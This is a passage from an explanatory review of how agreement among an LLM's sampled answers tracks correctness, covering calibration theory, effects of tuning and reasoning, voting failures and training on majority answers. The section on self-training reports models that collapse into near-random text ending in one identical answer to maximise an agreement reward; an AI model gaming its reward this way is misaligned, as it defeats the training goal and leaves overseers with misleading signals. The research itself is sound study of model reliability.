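Question difficulty explains much of the difference in calibration. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than the share of samples that give the leading answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 34% on SimpleQA and 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, and its calibration error was more than twice as high on the latter. The early studies mostly used problems on which the leading answer was likely to be right, so an answer with a high share was usually correct.

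Agreement ranked answers better on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond in all six groups of Ding's results. AIME was harder in every group, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The answer format is a more likely explanation, since wrong answers match by chance much more easily when there are only four options, as on GPQA-Diamond. The open reasoning models show the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.90 on AIME and 0.75 on GPQA-Diamond for eight samples, though the AIME figure comes from only 60 problems.

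Training also matters, but early studies found different effects. Lyu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the share's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B. Wang, Song and colleagues found that on GSM8K, tuning barely changed the score for Mistral-7B and lowered it from 0.156 to 0.086 for the larger Mixtral. The two studies used different tasks, and Wang, Song and colleagues sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.0 and the untuned ones at 0.6, which would have spread out the tuned models' answers. Changes in accuracy could also affect the Brier score, so neither comparison isolates tuning's effect on agreement.

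Training a model to reason at length may make agreement less informative about correctness. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement among gpt-oss-20b's answers separated right from wrong less well at high reasoning effort than at low effort. Althoubi compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons wrong answers matched each other more often with it on.

Finally, the AUROC can stay low on easy problems because many of them tie at a share of 1, meaning every sample gives the same answer. With eight samples on GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.76 for gpt-oss-20b. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) gives an extreme case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 60 GSM8K problems by greedy decoding and got four wrong. Sethi then drew three more samples for each problem, and all three matched the original answer for 58 of the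 60.

The AUROC was 0.75. Both answers with imperfect agreement were wrong, so they ranked below every right answer. The other two wrong answers tied with all the right ones, and each tie counts as half, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 1.00, so the signal could be anywhere from useless to perfect. In a separate run with the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B on 50 GSM8K problems, the AUROC was 0.92 with four samples and 0.95 with eight. Weaker models' answers vary more on these problems, so there is more disagreement for the share to measure.

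### Which models does the evidence cover?

The most detailed evidence is about models that are no longer current. The early studies cover Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models of the same period, and Ding's main data cover the gpt-4.1 family from 2025. The newest large calibration test covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and competing models. The only evidence on Claude Opus 4.7 comes from Ding's 48 questions, and the only evidence on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from Sethi's 60.

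There seems to be no published test of agreement against correctness for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest results come from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which had several models look three times for the mistake in each of 60 failed attempts by AI agents. The GPT-6 models gave the same answer all three times for most attempts, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so for only a minority. This suggests that newer models may repeat themselves more, at least on that task, but it doesn't show whether the repeated answers were right.

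*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested stated confidence in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly all its answers. In the version of the test without buried evidence, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. If the newest models also give the same answer in nearly every sample on most questions, a test of agreement will need harder problems and far more than 60 of them.

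## Why is agreement calibrated in some models and not in others?

Nearly all recent tests of agreement used models tuned after pretraining, and the leading share was often far above the accuracy. Researchers at Apple found that base models, which have only been through pretraining, usually have a leading share close to their accuracy if they answer without reasoning first. Their paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proposes an explanation that also suggests why tuning and reasoning can break this calibration.

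The explanation uses the function B, which assigns each response to an answer class. A model is calibrated over B's classes if the probability of the leading class matches how often that class is correct. If B put every response in a single class, any model would be perfectly calibrated, because that class would always have a probability of 1 and always count as correct. Calibration is much harder to achieve when B groups responses by final answer. The definition covers only the leading class, so a calibrated model can still give the other answers the wrong probabilities.

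### Calibration and the pretraining loss

Pretraining changes a model's weights to lower its *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. One way to lower the loss is to multiply the probability of every response with the leading answer by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The leading answer's probability drops from 0.7 to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of its different wordings stay the same. The part of the loss that depends on this probability falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per question.

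*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that this works in general. A model is perfectly calibrated over B's classes exactly when its test loss can't be lowered by any adjustment that changes the leading class's probability by an amount depending only on that probability. Among questions where the leading class has probability c, a slight upward adjustment changes the average loss at a rate of c minus the accuracy on those questions. So if c is higher than the accuracy, a slight downward adjustment lowers the loss, and if c is lower, a slight upward one does. If c equals the accuracy, no adjustment of any size helps, because the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the adjustment.

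This doesn't yet show that real models are calibrated. The full argument has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its test loss | Proved |
| Pretraining removes any error that the model can easily learn to correct | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker result |

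The second step is plausible partly because developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care more about accuracy, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident. The step also requires the test questions to resemble the pretraining text. The researchers wouldn't necessarily expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

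The model needs the third step because it writes one token at a time and can't change an answer's probability directly. Suppose the leading answer is Paris, with a probability of 0.7, and a response can start with "Paris", "London" or "It's". To lower Paris to 0.6, the model has to multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.64 and leave "London" alone before rescaling. If 70% of the responses that start with "It's" end in Paris, it has to multiply the probability of "It's" by 0.75. The model therefore needs to estimate, at every point, how likely the text so far is to end in the leading answer. The paper proves that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had these estimates. The adjustment is therefore simple to compute, but training might not find it.

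The researchers reduce this explanation to a testable condition. A base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key.

### Three predictions and over 650 tests

The first prediction is that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. The second is that preference tuning and reinforcement learning can break calibration, because they don't minimise cross-entropy loss. The third is that reasoning before answering can break it too, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

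The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Qwen, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets, after writing out their reasoning. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.

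| Model | Response style | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Well calibrated in nearly every test |
| Base | Reasoning first | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Reasoning first | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

All three predictions held up. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When a model is overconfident, though, higher accuracy limits its calibration error. The share of samples that agree can't exceed 1, so a model right 90% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 0.1 on average, while one right 10% of the time can overstate it by up to 0.9. This is one reason calibration errors are so large on hard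 questions.

A further experiment tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers. For each of the three response styles, the researchers gave five Qwen2.5 base models a LoRA adapter each, a small set of extra trainable weights. They trained the adapter to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the final answers the model had given in 50 samples, then compared its predictions with the model's answers on 2,000 other questions. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated.

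The correlation is based on only 15 combinations of model and style. Most of the poorly predicted ones involved reasoning, so the correlation could reflect some other difference between reasoning and direct answers. The results for the smallest model are more convincing evidence, because its adapter predicted poorly and its calibration was poor even when it answered in a single sentence.

### How tuning changes the share

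To separate the effects of different types of tuning, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. DPO trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, though the researchers tested only one family of models.

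Rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, and the first answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The reward therefore favors giving the first answer every time, even though it will be wrong on 40% of the questions. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect.

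Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most of the model families that Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They had up to 20 models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded each letter's probability. When a model answers immediately at a temperature of 1, this probability is the share of answers the letter would get over unlimited samples. Tuning often worsened calibration by moving nearly all the probability to one letter. Mistral's own tuned models were an exception, so the effect seems to depend on how developers tune a model.

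*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also favours supervised training. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The supervised version had an average calibration error of only 0.034. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the confidence itself. But the training data included tasks in which the model evaluated its own answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about agreement between samples.

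### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

When a base model reasons before answering GSM8K questions, its most common answer is almost always right but often has only a weak plurality of the samples. That answer's share of the samples then understates the accuracy of the majority vote, though it may still be a good estimate of expected accuracy, which Yang and colleagues use as their label.

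According to the loss argument, the model could lower its loss by giving the most common answer more often. To do that, it would have to predict its answer before it started reasoning. Majority voting doesn't require this prediction, because it always chooses the most common answer after the samples are finished.

Lyu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since explanations improved calibration in the larger models they tested. Part of the difference is probably due to their metric, the Brier score, which rewards accuracy and good ranking as well as calibration. Suppose a model that answers directly has a share of 0.3 on every question and is right 30% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. If reasoning raises the share to 0.6 and the accuracy to 95%, the calibration error rises to 0.35, but the Brier score improves to 0.17.

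Temperature may also contribute. The loss argument applies at a temperature of 1, which the Apple researchers used, while Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4. If a base model gives two one-token answers well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.4 raises the first to 0.73 and makes the model overconfident. When a model reasons first, a lower temperature usually increases a weak plurality's share of the samples, which makes the model less underconfident. Both effects make answers given after explanations look better calibrated relative to direct answers.

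Lyu and colleagues also averaged their results over a wider range of tasks, and some of their larger models were already tuned. A tuned model may be overconfident when it answers directly, so reasoning can improve its calibration by raising its accuracy. This happened in Ding's data, where gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1 had a lower calibration error on GPQA-Diamond with chain-of-thought prompting than without it. The metric can't be the reason for that result, so the type of model probably matters too. A proper test would run the same base and tuned models at both temperatures and report both metrics.

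### Long scientific questions

Müller and colleagues also tested agreement on long answers, using 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The questions ranged from grade-school arithmetic to GPQA, where responses averaged about 2,400 tokens. They sampled ten responses per prompt and scored each by the fraction of the other nine that reached the same final answer. They conclude that this score is well calibrated, while stated confidence, p(True) and a score based on token probabilities are not.

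This is weaker evidence than it seems against the finding that tuning and reasoning harm calibration, because the main statistic is the correlation between the score and the accuracy of responses with that score. If accuracy rose steadily from 40% at a score of 0 to 60% at a score of 1, the correlation would be perfect, even though unanimous answers would be wrong 40% of the time.

The multiple-choice format also makes unanimous mistakes look less serious. The models judged each option separately as right or wrong, and the score measures agreement on that judgment. If every sample accepts the same wrong option out of four and rejects the other three, the unanimous wrong answer counts as half right, because two of the rejected options were indeed wrong. The results show that agreement is more informative than the other scores on long answers, but they don't show that the leading share can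 be read as a probability. This part of the study also had no base models, so it can't show whether tuning made agreement less reliable.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

Some training methods reward agreement directly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) drew 32 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the most common answer in place of an answer key. Samples that matched it received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. After each update, they drew new samples from the changed model and found the most common answer again.

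This works well at first. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH or old AIME problems, accuracy on other competition problems peaked at roughly double the original model's, about the same level as training with correct answers. Other researchers apply the same method to the test questions themselves. This is the test-time training used on some of the Qwen models in the early-stopping experiments. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

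This can help even on questions where the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the model using the same weights for all questions. Each update combines the changes suggested by many questions. The changes from right majorities partly point in a common direction and add up, while those from wrong majorities are mostly unrelated and cancel out. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the combined update made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

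The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the correct labels, the direction of the update stayed the same. The update did not keep its direction when they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. They therefore expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions. Even where the method worked, training with correct answers eventually gave higher majority accuracy, while training on majority answers mainly made single samples more consistent.

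Drawing more samples doesn't fix a wrong majority, just as it doesn't in ordinary voting. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that training methods generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the samples grows each round.

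Longer training can make accuracy collapse. On DAPO, a larger set of competition problems, Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates. Agreement then jumped while accuracy on other problems collapsed. The model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. Training for more than two passes through MATH also led to a collapse.

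Other studies found the same failure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. All the samples for each problem agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answers from Qwen3-4B-Base rose briefly during training and then fell to zero.

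After such a collapse, the leading share is close to 1 and the accuracy close to 0, so the model is almost as badly calibrated as possible. Agreement is probably less trustworthy even before the collapse, because the reward pushes the share towards 1 whether or not the majority is right. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. This protects accuracy, but the reward still pushes agreement up.

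Training can also teach a model to predict agreement among its samples instead of rewarding that agreement. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's p(True) to match a score based on agreement among samples. Calibration error fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.137 to 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. AUROC fell in five of them, so better calibration sometimes came with worse ranking. Because the target comes from the model's own samples, the model still learns to be confident in a wrong answer that all the samples share.

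## When do wrong answers agree and right answers disagree?

When all the samples share an answer, every consensus measure gives it the same score whether it is right or wrong. They all share a wrong answer when it is by far the model's most probable one, and drawing more samples then makes the vote worse. Even if a model gives only two answers to a question and the wrong one has a probability of just 0.6, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong with many samples than with one.

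| Samples in the vote | 1 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is right | 40% | 32% | 27% | 15% | 2% |

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* proves that when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that a vote picks the right answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. If the leading wrong answer has probability u and the right one has probability v, a vote of b samples is right with a probability of at most (1 − (√u − √v)²)^b. For u = 0.6 and v = 0.1, this limit is 9% after 10 samples and 0.9% after 20.

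The paper also measured how often this happens, using nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems, so in most of the failures none of the nine samples was right. The rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is too short for some solutions.

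On harder problems too, the right answer was often missing from the samples when the majority vote was wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

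Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the responses were written reasoning, the answer rarely changed if the rule required five or six matches, and never changed if it required seven or eight. Running eight programs written by the model worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Programs may avoid some mistakes that written reasoning repeats, but the experiment doesn't show why they did better.

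### When every sample repeats the error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case of wrong answers agreeing. They call a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise. They counted both types for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA.

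Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So when a larger model is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong in every sample.

Tan and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could detect these errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they built two test sets with the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. One score came from a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two question sets.

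| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability of the response | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| p(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free score for detecting inconsistent errors, but it was roughly useless for self-consistent ones. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because their samples are unanimous and so have an entropy of zero. A right answer can at best tie with them, and it ranks as less reliable if even one of its samples differs. If 90% of the right answers were also unanimous, for example, the AUROC would be 0.45. The few AUROCs above 0.5 probably arise because the entropy calculation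 used different samples or included token probabilities.

The probe results show that a model's activations contain some information about errors that its sampled answers don't reveal. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap between models on GPQA-Diamond was much higher, but those figures covered only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options.

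Other forms of consistency can also mislead. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write something to a specification and then judge whether it met it. The models whose judgments most often matched their own intentions also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a doctor-checked set.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often

Models of different sizes or families also differ in their training, so comparing them can't show what makes errors match. Althoubi avoided this problem by comparing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each with its own reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't change the model's weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

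The main measure is the *match probability among wrong answers*, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If three of five wrong samples answer 40, one answers 35 and one answers 20, the match probability is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. Althoubi averages this over problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Problem set | Model | Match probability among wrong answers, reasoning off | Same, reasoning on | Problems with fewer than half the samples right, reasoning off | Same, reasoning on |
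|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |
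| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, all ten would rise about one time in 1,000. This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite right because they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences have a 95% interval that includes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from all ten differences being in the same direction.

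The comparison could be skewed because the two modes get different problems wrong. Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on 117 MATH-500 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. The match probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

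The experiment doesn't show why reasoning has this effect. A plausible explanation is that reasoning removes careless slips, which lead to many different answers, and leaves misunderstandings of the problem, which tend to lead to the same answer.

### Why voting gains about as much with reasoning

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. This works against the effect of matching errors.

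On a problem that a model usually gets right, taking a vote and choosing the most common answer discards the occasional mistake. When fewer than half the samples are right, the vote succeeds only if the wrong answers are scattered. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the wrong ones split 2, 2 and 1, but loses when all five are the same. Reasoning makes scattered errors less common, so the vote should fail more often on problems where most samples are wrong, but there are far fewer such problems when the model reasons.

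Althoubi checked this on eight models, four with reasoning and four without. On problems where at least one sample but fewer than half were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The rate was lower for the reasoning models, as expected, but the difference could be chance because they had so few problems of this type.

On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models had far fewer errors to remove. In both groups, voting removed an average of 25% of the errors a single sample makes. On the other four problem sets, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

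Agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.952 without reasoning to 0.918 with it on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other sets combined. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, although the drop didn't appear on every problem set.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond from two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question, he compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that a vote of 64 is right.

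| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy slightly. A made-up test of ten questions, each with four options, shows how this can happen.

| Questions | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the most common wrong answer | Accuracy with a vote of 64 | Change |
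|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.25 | 0.55 | About 0% | −25 points |
| Four | 0.50 | 0.17 | About 100% | +50 points |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average from 35% to 40%, because the gains are larger than the losses. With four options, the possible gains are also larger. If the right answer loses a large vote, it normally has a probability below 0.5, so voting lowers accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. If it wins, its probability may be only a little above 0.25, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

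The proportion of harmed questions exaggerates the harm, because it counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of 40. A user with one random question from this set would still do slightly better with a vote. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's, since Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But the high rates of harm weren't a chance finding, since Bahuguna predicted a rate of at least 33% before analysing 151 of the questions, and the rates on those were 60.3% and 65.6%.

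Agreement was a poor predictor of which questions voting would hurt. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was only 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed less.

The probabilities of the answer letters in individual samples didn't indicate a problem either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next option by hundreds of millions to one. The reasoning before the letter had apparently already determined the answer.

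Voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one when agreement is weak. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* compared greedy decoding with a vote among five sampled answers, using two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the model and problem set, voting changed 3% to 10.5% of answers from right to wrong and 4% to 12.5% from wrong to right. Voting lost more right answers than it gained in only one of eight tests, on MATH-500 with a Qwen model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

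In 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. Flagging votes in which the top answer had a low share would therefore have caught most of them, but it would miss errors that every sample repeats. Some of the wrong answers may also have won by chance, and more samples would have helped in those cases.

### Does a fixed preference explain wrong consensus?

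Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model has a fixed, high probability of giving it. They could also agree more than this probability predicts, for example if something pushes a whole batch towards the same answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* uses a simulation to separate these possibilities.

1. Set aside one batch of samples whose leading answer is wrong.
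2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate the probability of the right answer and of each wrong answer.
3. Simulate many batches of independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the ones whose leading answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average leading share in the simulated batches by the average in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that fixed preferences fully explain the agreement. If the real batches have an average share of 0.8 and the simulated ones have 0.6, the ratio is 0.75, and fixed preferences leave 25% of the agreement unexplained. The table gives the ratios measured without chain-of-thought prompting.

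| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Gemma4-26B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Fixed preferences explain all of the agreement for the open models but not for the gpt-4.1 family, especially on AIME. The ratios slightly above 1 occur because estimating the preferences from few samples makes them look stronger than they are. A simpler simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement for the gpt-4.1 family, so those models clearly give some wrong answers more often than others.

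Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain the contrast. On GPQA-Diamond, the open models were about as accurate as the gpt-4.1 family. On AIME, four of the open models were right on at most 5.4% of samples, which makes them a poor comparison. But Qwen3.5-122B was right on 22%, within the gpt-4.1 family's range, and its ratio was still 1.04.

The differences in this comparison could come from the model family or from how the researchers collected the samples. The gpt-4.1 samples come from Ding's data, which mix many people's prompts. The open models' samples all came from one fixed procedure, with a temperature of 0.7 and four batches of 32 samples per question.

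Differences between prompts alone could produce the remainder. Suppose one prompt makes a model answer 40 every time, another makes it answer 20 every time, and both answers are wrong. Every real batch then has a leading share of 1. Pooling the batches makes the model appear to give each answer half the time, so simulated batches of 50 would have an average leading share of only 0.56. The ratio would be 0.56, even though only the prompt connects the samples within a batch.

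This explanation seems more likely. Separate requests with the same prompt and settings are normally independent, so any model should have a ratio close to 1 under a fixed procedure. When the researchers let the simulated preferences vary between batches, the simulation more than accounted for the gpt-4.1 family's agreement on AIME. Testing gpt-4.1 with one fixed prompt would show whether any agreement remains unexplained. It would not show the source of a preference for a wrong answer, which could still be an error in the training data.

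### When several answers are right

Low agreement can be just as misleading when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions about headache drugs, each with 18 right answers in 20 samples. On the first question, which is about the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 are acetaminophen, a share of 0.9. On the second, which is about any over-the-counter headache drug, 12 are ibuprofen (0.6) and six are acetaminophen (0.3), although both drugs are right answers. A better normaliser wouldn't fix this, because the two answers are different.

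To measure the problem, the researchers built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. The questions cover six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers. Many come from templates like "Name one person who received this award between these years", where a wider range of years allows more right answers. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

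| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement | Average p(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.75 |

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, accuracy increased by 14 percentage points while agreement fell by 15. Agreement was close to accuracy for questions with one right answer but 26 points below it for questions with six. Average p(True) was too high throughout, but it changed much less than agreement because the model judges one proposed answer at a time.

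Agreement dropped nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 8-billion one. Larger models have learned more of the right answers, and their samples vary among them, which can make these models look less certain.

The proposed remedy, *Semantic Confidence Aggregation* (SCA), uses the token probabilities of the sampled responses to add up the probabilities of several answers, instead of using only the leading one. If a model gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.5 and acetaminophen 0.35, their total is 0.85. Answer counts can't replace these probabilities, because the shares of the sampled answers always add up to 1. Wang, Ni and colleagues tried a count-based version that left out answers with low shares, but it did worse than ordinary agreement on the full mix of questions.

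SCA had an AUROC of 0.767 on the full mix of questions, compared with 0.753 for ordinary agreement. On questions with one right answer, the two scored almost the same (0.805 and 0.802). The improvement is small, and AUROC doesn't show whether the totals are close to the actual chance of being right.

SCA also cannot distinguish several right answers from several plausible wrong ones. Two wrong answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.35 would get the same total of 0.85. SCA requires access to token probabilities, and it works best for short answers because any particular long response has a very low probability. Where possible, it is probably simpler to rewrite the question so that it has only one right answer, for example by asking for the first person who received an award instead of any recipient.

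## How is an agreement score turned into a probability and a decision?

The leading share can be higher or lower than the chance that an answer is right, so turning it into a probability requires problems with known answers. *Recalibration* uses these to fit a function that converts a share into an estimated probability of being correct. A person or program can then compare that probability with a threshold and decide whether to use the answer, withhold it or have someone check it.

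### Three ways to fit a correction

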